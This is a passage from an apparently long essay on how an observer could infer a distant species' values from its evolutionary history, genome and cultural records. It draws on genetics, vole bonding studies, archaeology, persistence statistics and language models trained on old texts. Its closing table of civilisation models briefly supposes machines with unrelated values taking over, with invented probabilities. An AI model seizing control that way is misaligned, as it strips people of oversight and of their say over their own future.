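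An agent's values about distant places are probably the hardest to infer. Selection had no chance to act on them, so two agents that want the same things nearby could want completely different things for another galaxy. The civilisations with the most power to affect distant places will probably have changed their surroundings so much that their ancestors' behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do.

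## What a genome reveals about wants

Many wants fit a species' evolutionary history. The species' genome is a product of that history, so it might show which of those wants the species actually acquired.

A genome could cause an animal's wants, given a womb and an upbringing, without containing any description of them. Similarly, a bread recipe doesn't describe the smell of a fresh loaf, but anyone who follows it in a working kitchen will produce that smell. A reader who had never come across flour or ovens could study the recipe for years without learning what the smell is like. Whether an observer could compute an animal's wants from its genome depends on what else the observer knows.

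There is good evidence that genes can cause complicated behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Zador reports in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome, because an animal that can cope at birth has an advantage over one that has to learn. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, fewer of the rival's young will survive the month. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would have to learn where the local groves are.

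Animals with the same genome can also want different things. A female honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker, depending mainly on what the workers feed her. A queen attacks rival queens and lays eggs, while a worker nurses her sisters and may die defending the hive. An observer couldn't tell from a female honeybee's complete genome whether she was a queen or a worker.

### Less than a gigabyte

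The human genome contains about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 0.8 gigabytes. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 synapses.

A complete list of the brain's connections would have to identify the neuron at the end of each synapse. Identifying one of about 86 billion neurons takes roughly 36 bits, so the list would fill almost 600,000 genomes. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram.

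An animal with a small genome can still have many complex wants, because a short set of instructions can produce a complex result. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi because it contains a method for calculating them rather than the digits themselves. Genes can similarly build a large brain by reusing the same instructions. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) compares this process to lossy compression, which keeps the most useful patterns and discards detail. The genome's size does limit how many independent details the genes can specify, and the rest must come from the animal's surroundings or from chance.

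*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a machine-learning system that can turn a small set of numbers into something as detailed as a picture of a face. In this analogy, evolution compresses information into the genome, and the embryo decodes it as it grows. This would explain why most traits depend on many genes. But the analogy is discouraging for an observer who has only the genome, because compressed numbers mean little without their decoder, which here is a living embryo.

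The biologist Sydney Brenner once told a meeting that people would one day compute a mouse from its DNA sequence alone. In a 1994 interview, Web of Stories' *Are organisms computable by their DNA*, he said he should have added "and some initial conditions". Those conditions include a fertilised egg containing the molecules that read DNA, as well as the surrounding temperature and the hormones and food that the embryo receives. For an extinct mammal, a biologist might be able to use the egg and womb of a living relative, but nobody could do that for a species from another planet.

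An observer who somehow knew all this would still have to simulate the embryo's growth. If members of the species learn from one another, the simulation would also have to include a family and probably a village. If it worked, the observer could watch the simulated creature make choices, such as between two dishes, but would still need a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, to tell the creature's mistakes from its wants.

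### Learned concepts and the fear of death

Alex Turner, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome can't hard-wire most human values. His main example is the fear of death. He assumes that people learn the concept of death, and that each brain stores it in neurons that nobody could have identified in advance. A hard-wired fear of death would need a circuit linking those neurons to a fear response. But the genome is fixed before the brain learns anything, so it can't specify which neurons to link. Turner concludes that genes don't directly make people afraid of death. He applies the same reasoning to thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner or helping one's family.

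Signals from the senses are different because they arrive in predictable places. The genome could specify a detector for cute faces that receives signals from the eye and triggers a reward. Zador reports that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight. People may similarly inherit a tendency to notice shapes like spiders and snakes, which makes it easier to learn to fear them. Turner therefore expects the genome to specify fairly simple machinery, and people to learn their more abstract values.

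Turner argues that specifying a concept's rough location in the brain would not be enough, even though most people store similar concepts in similar places, because people born blind organise their brains quite differently. A circuit wired to the usual location for the idea of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

A reader of Turner's argument suggested that a circuit wouldn't need to know a concept's location in the brain if it could identify the concept by examples. If genes supplied rough templates of a few trees, a search of the mature brain could find whichever neuron responded most strongly to all of them. Death could similarly be identified as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to act. The match wouldn't have to be exact, since people who believe in ghosts have an unusual concept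 of death but still one close enough to make them avoid lions. Someone else objected that children often have to be told that death isn't just a long sleep. People would also learn to avoid death without any special circuit, because it prevents them from getting almost everything else they want.

Imprinting shows how genes can specify a want without describing its object. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees and becomes attached to it. This is nearly always its mother, but it can be a person if one is there instead. An observer who worked out this rule from the gosling's genome would still need to know what is usually near the nest to predict what goslings become attached to.

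Turner never gave more than about an 8% chance that evolution had found a way for genes to access several interesting learned concepts. Another reader thought this underestimated the mechanisms genes could build on. Animals regulated hunger and other bodily needs long before they had large brains. Later brains could attach new learning to these older signals, so genes could make an animal want to eat without access to its learned concept of food.

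Turner's argument about what the genome doesn't describe is fairly convincing, but it doesn't rule out that genes cause a fear of death. Turner accepts that genes help to build the whole adult brain and all its concepts.

### Rewards that steer learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safer, divides it into two systems in the third part of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026). The *learning subsystem* takes up over 90% of the human brain, including the cortex. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and drives that the genes specify, and it sends rewards to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simple comparison, a squirrel and a person learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's brain rewards burying nuts and the person's brain rewards high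 status.

This division explains why mice need two systems for vision. The visual cortex learns patterns from whatever a mouse sees, so genes can't attach an escape reflex to the neurons that will later represent a hawk. A separate circuit in the brainstem detects a dark shape expanding overhead and makes the mouse run.

Byrnes guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the human reward system, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. He is fond of the Charles River, for example, but nobody has a gene for liking it. His genes probably affect his taste in scenery, and he would like the river a little more if he had had his first kiss there.

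Some physical evidence fits this account. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), recent atlases of the mouse brain show that the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats the same types. The paper proposes that the deep regions need this variety because each drive and reflex had to evolve separately. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these cells can cause thirst, itching or nausea. However, the same regions also control breathing and swallowing, so the variety of cell types doesn't show how many are involved in wanting.

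If Byrnes is right, an observer's task would be much smaller than reading a whole brain. Apart from the environment, the reward system is most of the input to Pope's equation, and it might be small enough to study. But rewards are only the starting point for learning, which usually produces proxies for them. The observer also couldn't infer the rewards from how clever the species was. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social drives.

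### What heritability measures

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised Turner and Pope's account. Studies of twins and other relatives suggest that genetic differences explain some of the differences in people's values, and the genetic influence on behavioural traits tends to increase between childhood and adulthood. Miller thinks this influence should decrease if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and everything else comes from experience. He also argues that selection preserves genes that happen to build better adaptations, without ever needing to locate anything in a finished brain. If genes had to scan the adult body to produce a complex adaptation, he writes, they couldn't produce a spine or a retina.

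Genes can arrange for muscles to attach to a spine because it grows in a predictable place. A learned concept has no such place, so the comparison with a spine misses part of Turner's point. Turner and Pope replied that they were describing how genes influence values, not how strongly. One of them guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Genes could make someone better at mathematics by changing how part of the brain learns, without encoding any mathematical knowledge.

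Byrnes doesn't find the increase with age surprising either. Suppose a girl's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she never hears any at home. She will probably come across them as an adult, and they will then appeal to her more than to most people.

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that genetic differences account for. Suppose members of the food-storing species differ in how much they give away, and genes account for 6 units of variance and upbringing for 4. Heritability is then 6/10, or 60%. If families begin to raise their children more alike, so that upbringing accounts for only 1 unit, heritability rises to 6/7, or about 86%, even though nobody's genes have changed. As Turkheimer points out in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, people easily forget this and treat heritability as a fixed biological property of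 a trait.

An observer can also learn little from heritability about what members of a population have in common. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, but finger number can have a low heritability because accidents cause many of the differences among adults. If all members of a species love their young because of genes they share, and any differences in the strength of that love come from upbringing, its heritability is zero. This limitation matters because the question of what a species most wants is mainly about what its members share.

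Miller's evidence shows that genetic differences can change values. This supports the idea that a species with a very different genome could have very different values, but it doesn't show what those values would be.

### Predicting differences between people

Even for differences between people, genomes have limited predictive power. Early studies looked for single genes with large effects on intelligence, depression or crime and, as *Missing Heritability* recounts, they mostly failed. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence most such traits, and a single variant may explain only 0.1% or 0.01% of the variation. Researchers now compare the genomes of very large groups of people and combine the small effects into a *polygenic score*:

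*S* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the number of copies of variant *i* that a person carries, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated effect of each copy. In 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from about three million people to build a score that explained 12–16% of the variation in how long people stayed in education.

Some of a genetic score's predictive power comes from families and not from a person's own genes. Educated parents pass on their genes, but they may also fill the house with books. Comparing siblings helps to separate these effects, because siblings share a home but inherit different random selections of their parents' genes. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* compared more than 29,500 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The effects of scores for occupational status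 fell by more than half, and those for education and income fell by similar amounts. The share of variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so if a score explains 12% of the variation across a population and half of its effect comes from a person's own genes, that half explains about 3%.

Other scores lose less accuracy within families. *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* (2025) used data from 10,000 twin pairs to test a score for externalising behaviour, which includes aggression and rule-breaking. The score predicted conduct problems and ADHD symptoms with little distortion from family background. It explained less of the variation in callous and unemotional traits, which are closer to a person's values.

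The results also vary widely by trait. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) used scores for general cognitive ability. For English results at age 16, the standardised effect was 0.37 in identical twins and 0.24 in fraternal twins, which when squared gives about 14% and 6% of the variation. For problems with peers at age 21, the same calculation gives about 3% for women and less than 1% for men. Differences this large between groups were rare in the study.

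An observer with the package couldn't even build such a score, which requires a large number of genomes and a measurement of the trait in each individual. The package contains only one complete genome. The library might describe a famously generous merchant, but it wouldn't include the merchant's genetic variants.

### Voles that bond without the receptor

Animal experiments can test the role of a single gene. Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Fewer than 5% of mammal species are socially monogamous in this way, according to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, and the closely related meadow and montane voles are not. The wish to stay with a partner therefore looked like a value that researchers might trace to a particular gene.

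One candidate was the gene for a receptor that responds to vasopressin, a hormone that also acts in the brain. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) reports that blocking this receptor in male voles before mating can prevent them from coming to prefer their partner. A repetitive stretch of DNA near the gene varies in length, and *The Molecular Basis of Love* links its length to how much of the receptor individual voles produce. The paper also describes a similar stretch in humans. Men with shorter versions reported weaker bonds and worse marriages.

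The human result may not hold up, because most attempts to link single genes to complicated behaviour have failed. The repetitive DNA near the vole gene doesn't explain monogamy in general. In 2006, Sabine Fink and colleagues found it in 23 of the 25 rodent species they checked, including species that don't form pairs.

Researchers had stronger evidence for the oxytocin receptor. Infusing the hormone oxytocin into a female prairie vole's brain made her prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocked the receptor prevented this. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues used gene editing to create three lines of voles with no working receptor. Each vole lived with a mate for a week, then chose between that mate and a stranger of the opposite sex. In all three lines, males and females spent more time huddling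 with their mates than with the strangers. These voles also cared for their young, although the mothers raised fewer and lighter pups.

The drugs in the earlier experiments may have affected other receptors too. Voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may also develop another way of forming bonds, which an adult vole given a drug wouldn't have time to do. Berendzen and colleagues didn't find higher levels of oxytocin or vasopressin in their edited voles but couldn't rule out subtler changes.

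In a follow-up, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) found that the receptor still makes a difference, especially to males. Females without it clearly preferred their partners after six hours together. After five days together, all ten normal males preferred their partners, but only five of the nine males without the receptor did, and three strongly preferred a stranger. The groups were small, but the results suggest that losing the same gene can affect one animal's attachments and not another's.

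Upbringing can also change how voles bond. In *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation*, Barrett, Arambula and Young (2015) isolated newborn voles for three hours a day during their first two weeks. As adults, the isolated females were less likely to form a preference for a partner, although the density of their oxytocin receptors hadn't changed.

Prairie voles with a broken oxytocin receptor gene can usually still form bonds. An observer who received the genome of one in 2022 would have been likely to predict otherwise, because most of the published evidence suggested that such a vole couldn't bond.

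### Models that read DNA

Computer models can now predict some of a genome's effects without an experiment. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads about a million letters of DNA at a time and predicts thousands of kinds of measurement along them, including how active genes are and how accessible the DNA is to the molecules that read it. DeepMind has since released an atlas that, according to Switzerland Omics (2026), includes a score for every possible single-letter change. The human genome has about nine billion such changes, because each letter could be replaced by any of three others.

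Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from all the main branches of life. Selection tends to preserve important sequences, so a mutation that makes such a sequence much less probable under the model is often harmful. The model can therefore help identify harmful mutations, and can also generate new sequences.

Neither model predicts what an animal wants. AlphaGenome can predict that a mutation will make a gene less active in a certain type of cell. Someone would then have to work out how this changes the cell, how the changed cells connect, what the resulting brain learns, and what the animal does. Even differences in gene activity between individuals remain hard to predict. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (2025) found some improvement, but *Predicting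 non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026) still lists the combined effects of variants in a personal genome among the model's limitations.

Both models also learned from life on Earth. AlphaGenome needed measurements from human and mouse cells, and Evo 2 needed genomes from many related species. A single genome from another planet would supply neither, so the observer couldn't simply retrain them.

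Some wants are much easier to connect with genes than pair bonding is. Cats have a broken version of a gene that most mammals need to taste sweetness, and they show no preference for sugar. A biologist who had never observed a cat could have predicted this from its genome. The gene affects a sense, and Turner expects genes to influence wants most directly through the senses. Cats also have no other receptor that detects sweetness.

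But to make that prediction, the biologist must already know what the gene does in other mammals. Nobody has studied the relatives of the species in the package, and its genome isn't labeled. If the species had its own biologists, any textbooks they left in the library would help the observer more than any model trained on Earth's DNA.

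## What cultural records reveal and conceal

British ships carried about three million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The navy then spent decades hunting slave ships. British genes hardly changed over those few generations, so an observer with only the genome couldn't have told which attitude to the slave trade to expect.

The difference came from culture, the arguments, religions and institutions that people pass on to one another. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute much of the turn against slavery to Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that they are equal before him. They suggest that this belief may have helped Christianity spread by giving Christians a reason to send missionaries abroad. They doubt that people would have turned against slavery whatever their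 religion, though they would like to think so. If they are right, an observer who met our ancestors on the savannah would have had to predict the course of particular religious arguments to foresee that change. A different species would also have reacted differently to the same arguments, and each reaction would have taken its history further from ours.

Historians disagree about how much religion contributed to Britain's turn against slavery. Christians had tolerated slavery for most of seventeen centuries, and slaveholders quoted the Bible in its defence. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery largely because the Caribbean sugar colonies were losing their economic importance, but Seymour Drescher later found that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown points out that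 many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised a campaign against it. He argues that the American Revolution, which began as a dispute over taxes, turned that dislike into action. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to prove their virtue. Quakers and evangelical Christians led the campaign that followed, so Brown's account treats both religion and the war as important.

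If the observer's library stopped in 1700, it would include a Bible containing Paul's statement that there is "neither bond nor free" in Christ and, in another letter under his name, an instruction to slaves to obey their masters. The observer could see that the ideas for an anti-slavery movement existed, but not that anyone would act on them.

We also can't easily tell how contingent the abolition of slavery was. Enslaved people didn't need a doctrine to want freedom, and those in the French colony that became Haiti won it by revolt. But concern for slaves had to spread among people in no danger of becoming slaves. This didn't depend entirely on Christianity, since the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9, though he withdrew the ban three years later. A lasting mass movement against slavery arose in a group of societies in close contact, so we have roughly one case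 to judge from.

### Tools, institutions and beliefs

Most human societies left no writing, and archaeologists have long argued about how much they can learn about what people in those societies believed. In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked the inferences archaeologists can draw from remains by difficulty, a ranking that became known as the *ladder of inference*. Techniques are the easiest to infer, followed by how people got their food and other goods. Social and political institutions are considerably harder, and religion and spiritual life are the hardest.

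An archaeologist can test how a stone axe was used by copying it and chopping down a tree, because wood and stone behave as they always have. An unused axe placed in a bog may have been an offering, but no experiment will show to whom. Hawkes's order runs roughly from means to ends, so a species' values are among the hardest things for an observer to infer.

M. A. Smith, an archaeologist who worked with Hawkes, was even more doubtful. As *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology* recounts, she accepted in 1955 that scientific methods had greatly improved archaeologists' data, but thought their interpretations still contained untestable conjecture. She warned that an archaeologist might find the tub but miss Diogenes, the Greek philosopher said to have lived in one to show his contempt for wealth.

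Younger archaeologists thought this was too pessimistic. The American archaeologist Lewis Binford argued in 1962 that people's institutions and beliefs had shaped the objects they left behind, so better methods could recover those institutions and beliefs from the objects. His paper started what became known as the new archaeology. According to *Re-Constructing Archaeology*, this approach was dominant by about 1972, though some archaeologists dissented.

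Another reply came from archaeologists who thought the new archaeology paid too little attention to meaning. *Reading the past* describes material culture as "meaningfully constituted", which implies that people's ideas affect how they make and use things. If the species in the package buried everyone in identical graves, its members may have been equals, or the rich may have used plain graves to hide the inequality. An archaeologist could compare the graves with the houses and look for signs that some members ate much better than others. This would help settle whether they were equal, but finding out whether they believed they should be would be harder.

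### What an intact vase shows

Remains can also show what people took care not to change. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room where a vase is in the way. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the vase. But people have been using the room for some time, and the vase would probably be broken if they hadn't walked around it, so the robot can infer that they want it intact.

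The algorithm starts from a single state of the room, *s*<sub>0</sub>, and looks for the wants that best explain it. It describes each possible state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. A set of weights, *θ*, represents how much the person likes or dislikes each feature. The algorithm then follows four steps:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Work out how a person with those weights would behave, assuming that people choose better actions more often but make random mistakes.
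3. Calculate how likely that behaviour was to produce *s*<sub>0</sub> over the *T* steps before the robot arrived.
4. Adjust the weights to make *s*<sub>0</sub> more probable, and repeat until no adjustment helps.

The probability in the third step is

*P*(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *θ*) = Σ *P*(*s*<sub>−T</sub>) × Π *P*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *θ*) × *P*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)

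Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the room at step *t* and *a*<sub>t</sub> is what the person does. The sum covers every history that could have ended in *s*<sub>0</sub>, and the product covers every step in that history.

Suppose someone has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase and had an even chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would survive all ten with a probability of (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. If she cared and had only a 1% chance of breaking it each time, it would survive with a probability of about 90%. The intact vase is therefore over 900 times as probable if she cares. After one crossing, it would be only about twice as probable. A vase on a shelf she couldn't reach would survive either way, so its condition would not be evidence of whether she cared.

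To reason this way, the algorithm must already know how the room works, which features might matter, how long the person has been there and what the room might have looked like at the start. Its second step also assumes a planner, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A person who longed to smash the vase but always did the opposite of what she wanted would leave the room in the same state.

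Physics is the same everywhere, so an observer can use it to infer some of what a distant agent did. If a terrace wall has stood for a thousand years on a wet hillside, someone must have repaired it. The wall doesn't show whether they revered it or just needed flat ground to grow food. A human observer would also list the features that humans notice, such as walls and vases, and could miss that the species arranged its cities by smell.

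### Folktales and marriage rules

Researchers can test some inferences from culture on humans, because there are other ways to find out what living people value. In *Folklore*, Michalopoulos and Xue (2021) used a catalogue of the oral traditions of about 1,000 societies. They first checked that the tales reflected what was already known about each society's surroundings and way of life, then used the tales to fill gaps in what anthropologists had recorded, such as whether a society traded or believed in a high god.

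They also compared the tales with people's attitudes. Societies whose tales portray men as dominant and women as submissive have tended to give women a lower position, and still do. People are more averse to risk if their ancestors told stories in which challenges usually end badly. People today are more trusting where tricksters in the tales are often punished.

The last result would have been hard to predict from the tales alone. We might expect a society full of cheats to tell many stories about punishing them, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that its members trusted nobody. Michalopoulos and Xue could check this against measurements of trust. An observer with the package would have to guess, or find a culture in the library whose dealings with strangers were well documented.

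Institutions may also have lasting effects on values. In the Middle Ages, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church banned marriage between increasingly distant relatives, eventually as far as sixth cousins, and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019) that these rules broke up clans, and that children who grew up outside a clan had less reason to learn obedience and loyalty to relatives and more reason to learn to deal fairly with strangers.

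Schulz and colleagues tested this theory in three ways. Across countries, the number of centuries under the Western Church correlated at 0.63 with a scale combining 17 measures of individualism, independence and fairness or trust towards strangers. Time under the Eastern Church, which never banned cousin marriage as broadly, had much weaker links with these measures. The pattern was similar when they compared regions within European countries by their exposure to the Western Church, and adult children of immigrants by where their parents came from. They caution that they can't firmly establish the cause without a decisive natural experiment.

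If this is right, marriage rules would be very useful to an observer, because a library is likely to contain them and they would help predict how members of a species treat strangers.

### How neighbours mislead statisticians

*Persistence studies*, which link present attitudes or incomes to the distant past of the same places, often report very strong results. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) suspects that geography produces many of these results. Rich places tend to have rich neighbours, so a map of income has a few broad areas of high values, as would a map of medieval heresy trials. These areas will often line up by chance, even if income and heresy trials are unrelated.

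Kelly simulated pairs of unrelated variables at 200 random places on a square map. When the resemblance between nearby places faded over a tenth of the map's width, about 20% of the pairs appeared significantly related at the 5% level. When it faded over three tenths, nearly half did. The results of only about a quarter of 27 published persistence studies held up once Kelly allowed for this resemblance.

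In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) corrected the main results of 30 studies for geographical trends and the resemblance between neighbours. Five of the studies link past conditions to present values. In the table, *p* is the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong.

| Past condition | Value today | Original *p* | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
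| Tales that punish tricksters | Trust | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Unstable climate | Importance of tradition | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| Crop yields | Long-term orientation | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Intensive kinship | Individualism | Below 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Slave exports | Trust in neighbours | Below 0.001 | 0.58 |

The result about tricksters is one of only two among the 30 with a corrected *p* below 0.05, and 30 studies of nonexistent effects would produce one or two such results by luck. In a further test, Conley and Kelly couldn't rule out at the 5% level that trust simply follows a geographical trend with some noise.

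They stress that they haven't disproved any individual study. The past may have large effects that the available data can't reliably estimate. They also tested only Schulz and colleagues' comparison across countries. Children of immigrants who grew up in the same country share many surroundings, so comparing them gives better evidence that families passed something down. But their parents' countries still resemble neighbouring countries, so the statistical problem remains.

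An observer studying another planet's cultures would face the same problem. For most of the 30 studies, Conley and Kelly divided the map into about four large regions and treated those as independent. A library from 40 neighbouring cultures might contain only a few independent cases, and the observer could not check the pattern on a second planet.

### Language models trained on old texts

An observer could also train a language model, a program that learns to predict text, on everything in the library and then ask it questions. Ordinary language models are a poor test of this idea because their training texts include accounts of what happened after the period being studied. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* compares them to historians of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the Second World War. Researchers have therefore begun to train models only on texts from before a certain date.

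Talkie is the largest of these, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text from before 1931. Talkie's answers to questions about the future describe a second world war as unlikely and depict 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares Talkie with several smaller models, whose training texts end as early as 1875, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for Classical Chinese.

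*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Each of its 866 questions specifies a kind of writer and a date. For example, a model might have to write what a Quaker periodical in the 1860s could have said about the treatment of Native Americans. The correct answers come from 187 texts of the period, including diaries, trial records and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man.

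One version of the test checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the real answer than to several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that called for a short passage in a writer's voice, Talkie did so 25% of the time, while a model of the same design trained on modern web pages did so 14% of the time. Training on old texts clearly helped, but each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed 12.5% to 25% of the time. When the models wrote their own answers, the best commercial models did better than those trained only on old texts, but Underwood and colleagues found none of them fully persuasive.

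Even a perfect score on *Chronologic* would show only that a model writes like writers from the period. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models reflect surviving archives and don't simulate past minds or populations. It distinguishes three levels of claims: those about texts, about public discussion and about what a whole population thought. The questions in *Chronologic* concern the first two.

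Testing a claim about a population requires a survey, and modern opinion polling only began in the 1930s, after Talkie's texts stop. *ChronoCulture* (2026) shows what a suitable test might look like. It asks present-day models to predict how people in a given country and period answered survey questions, such as whether people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. The most common answer to that question in France was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020. Researchers could instead train a model on texts that stop in 1950, leaving out any reports of polls from the 1940s, and compare its predictions with those polls. Accurate predictions would be the most direct evidence so far that a library can reveal what a population wanted.

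### Who wrote the library and what survived

Until fairly recently, few people could write, and fewer could publish. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that surviving texts therefore overrepresent literate people with connections to institutions, and that nobody should treat a model trained on them as a typical person of the time. Suppose 5% of a species could write, and 80% of those writers praised war. The share of the species that favoured war could be anywhere from 4%, if everyone else hated it, to 99%, if everyone else loved it. Reading more of the writers' texts can't narrow this range without other evidence.

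Writers with different positions in society can also disagree about the same events. One question in *Chronologic* is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. An 1882 colonial government report credited his advocacy with deciding the matter. In 1922 the Indian historian Baman Das Basu replied that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, and that the Hindu College was founded long before Macaulay wrote about education. An observer with only the government's report might conclude that Indians had not wanted Western schools.

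Elite authorship matters much more to an observer who wants to benefit the whole species than to one who wants to predict what a civilisation will do with its power. If the people who wrote the books also commanded the armies, their values are the ones the second observer needs to study.

Texts also survive for reasons unrelated to how much anyone cared about them. The Mycenaean Greeks kept palace records on unbaked clay tablets, which would normally have crumbled, but the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them hard. Almost all the surviving tablets are administrative, with lists of sheep, grain and workers. None contains a poem, but this does not show that the Mycenaeans had no interest in poetry.

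An observer who knew how likely each kind of text was to survive could correct for this. Suppose the library has 900 hymnbooks and 100 account books, and that half of all hymnbooks survived but only one in twenty account books did. The species originally had 1,800 hymnbooks and 2,000 account books, so it was much less devout than the surviving collection suggests. To estimate the survival rates, the observer could count how many of the books mentioned in other texts are still in the library. This would work better for hymnbooks than for account books, because few authors mention account books.

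### What people profess and what they do

Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while owning hundreds of people. An observer who had the Declaration of Independence but not his estate records would badly misjudge how he acted. If a value is something an agent acts on, the estate records are better evidence of what he valued, although the Declaration shows which ideals he expected others to admire.

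Small habits can be informative because people don't think of them as expressing their values. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that diplomats in New York from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get parking tickets and less likely to pay them. Most of these diplomats would presumably have said they respected the law. But the tickets don't show whether the diplomats cared less about strangers or were just used to different rules at home.

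Laws can also be evidence of behaviour that lawmakers disliked. The medieval Church's ban on marriage between cousins shows what churchmen wanted, but they would have had little reason to keep extending and enforcing it if nobody wanted to marry a cousin. Someone who had only church law to read could learn the values of the people who made the rules and indirectly infer the conflicting desires of the people who had to follow them.

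The most difficult texts to interpret are those written by people who expected to be judged. In texts that ancient Egyptians placed in tombs, the dead person tells a court of gods that he has not stolen, lied or killed. Such a text is good evidence of what Egyptians thought the gods would punish, but it is almost worthless as evidence that the tomb's owner was honest, since a thief would have wanted the same text.

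The same reasoning applies to any flattering statement. If a kind species and a cruel one hoping to look kind would each have a 90% chance of writing a book in praise of kindness, the book doesn't help an observer tell them apart. A species that had thought of ECL would have a particular reason to edit its library, because distant agents might do more for a species that seemed generous or easy to please. Older texts whose authors had never imagined readers on another planet would be more reliable, unless somebody later removed the embarrassing ones.

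A sender also chooses what goes into the package, and could leave out a century of massacres without forging anything. Forging the merchants' accounts would be harder, because the payments in one merchant's books have to match the receipts in another's, and the grain they record has to be enough to feed the population. An observer who found no accounts from one century, but thousands from the centuries before and after it, would have good reason to ask what happened in it.

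## Models of possible civilisations

What an observer infers from an agent's evolutionary history, genome and cultural records depends on what they already believe about how civilisations develop. If a century of accounts is missing, an observer who thinks civilisations often massacre their neighbours will suspect that somebody hid a massacre, while one who thinks they often build archives out of wood will suspect that an archive burned down.

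A *civilisation model* is an account of how civilisations arise and change that assigns probabilities to the values they end up with. If *r* is the record, *v* is a possible set of values and *M* is a model, then

*P*(*v* | *r*) = Σ *P*(*v* | *M*, *r*) × *P*(*M* | *r*), summing over the models.

By Bayes's theorem, *P*(*M* | *r*) is proportional to *P*(*r* | *M*) × *P*(*M*). The observer therefore weights each model *M* by how plausible it was before they opened the package, multiplied by how probable the contents *r* would be if the model were true.

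Suppose the library's records end when the species builds its first computers, and the merchants' accounts show regular payments to unrelated orphans. The observer wants to know whether whoever controls this civilisation 10,000 years later will care about strangers on other planets. The table gives three models with invented numbers.

| Model | Chance of a record like this | Chance of caring about strangers later |
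|---|---|---|
| Concern for others widens as societies trade | 30% | 80% |
| Competition wears generosity away | 10% | 20% |
| Machines with unrelated values take over | 20% | 5% |

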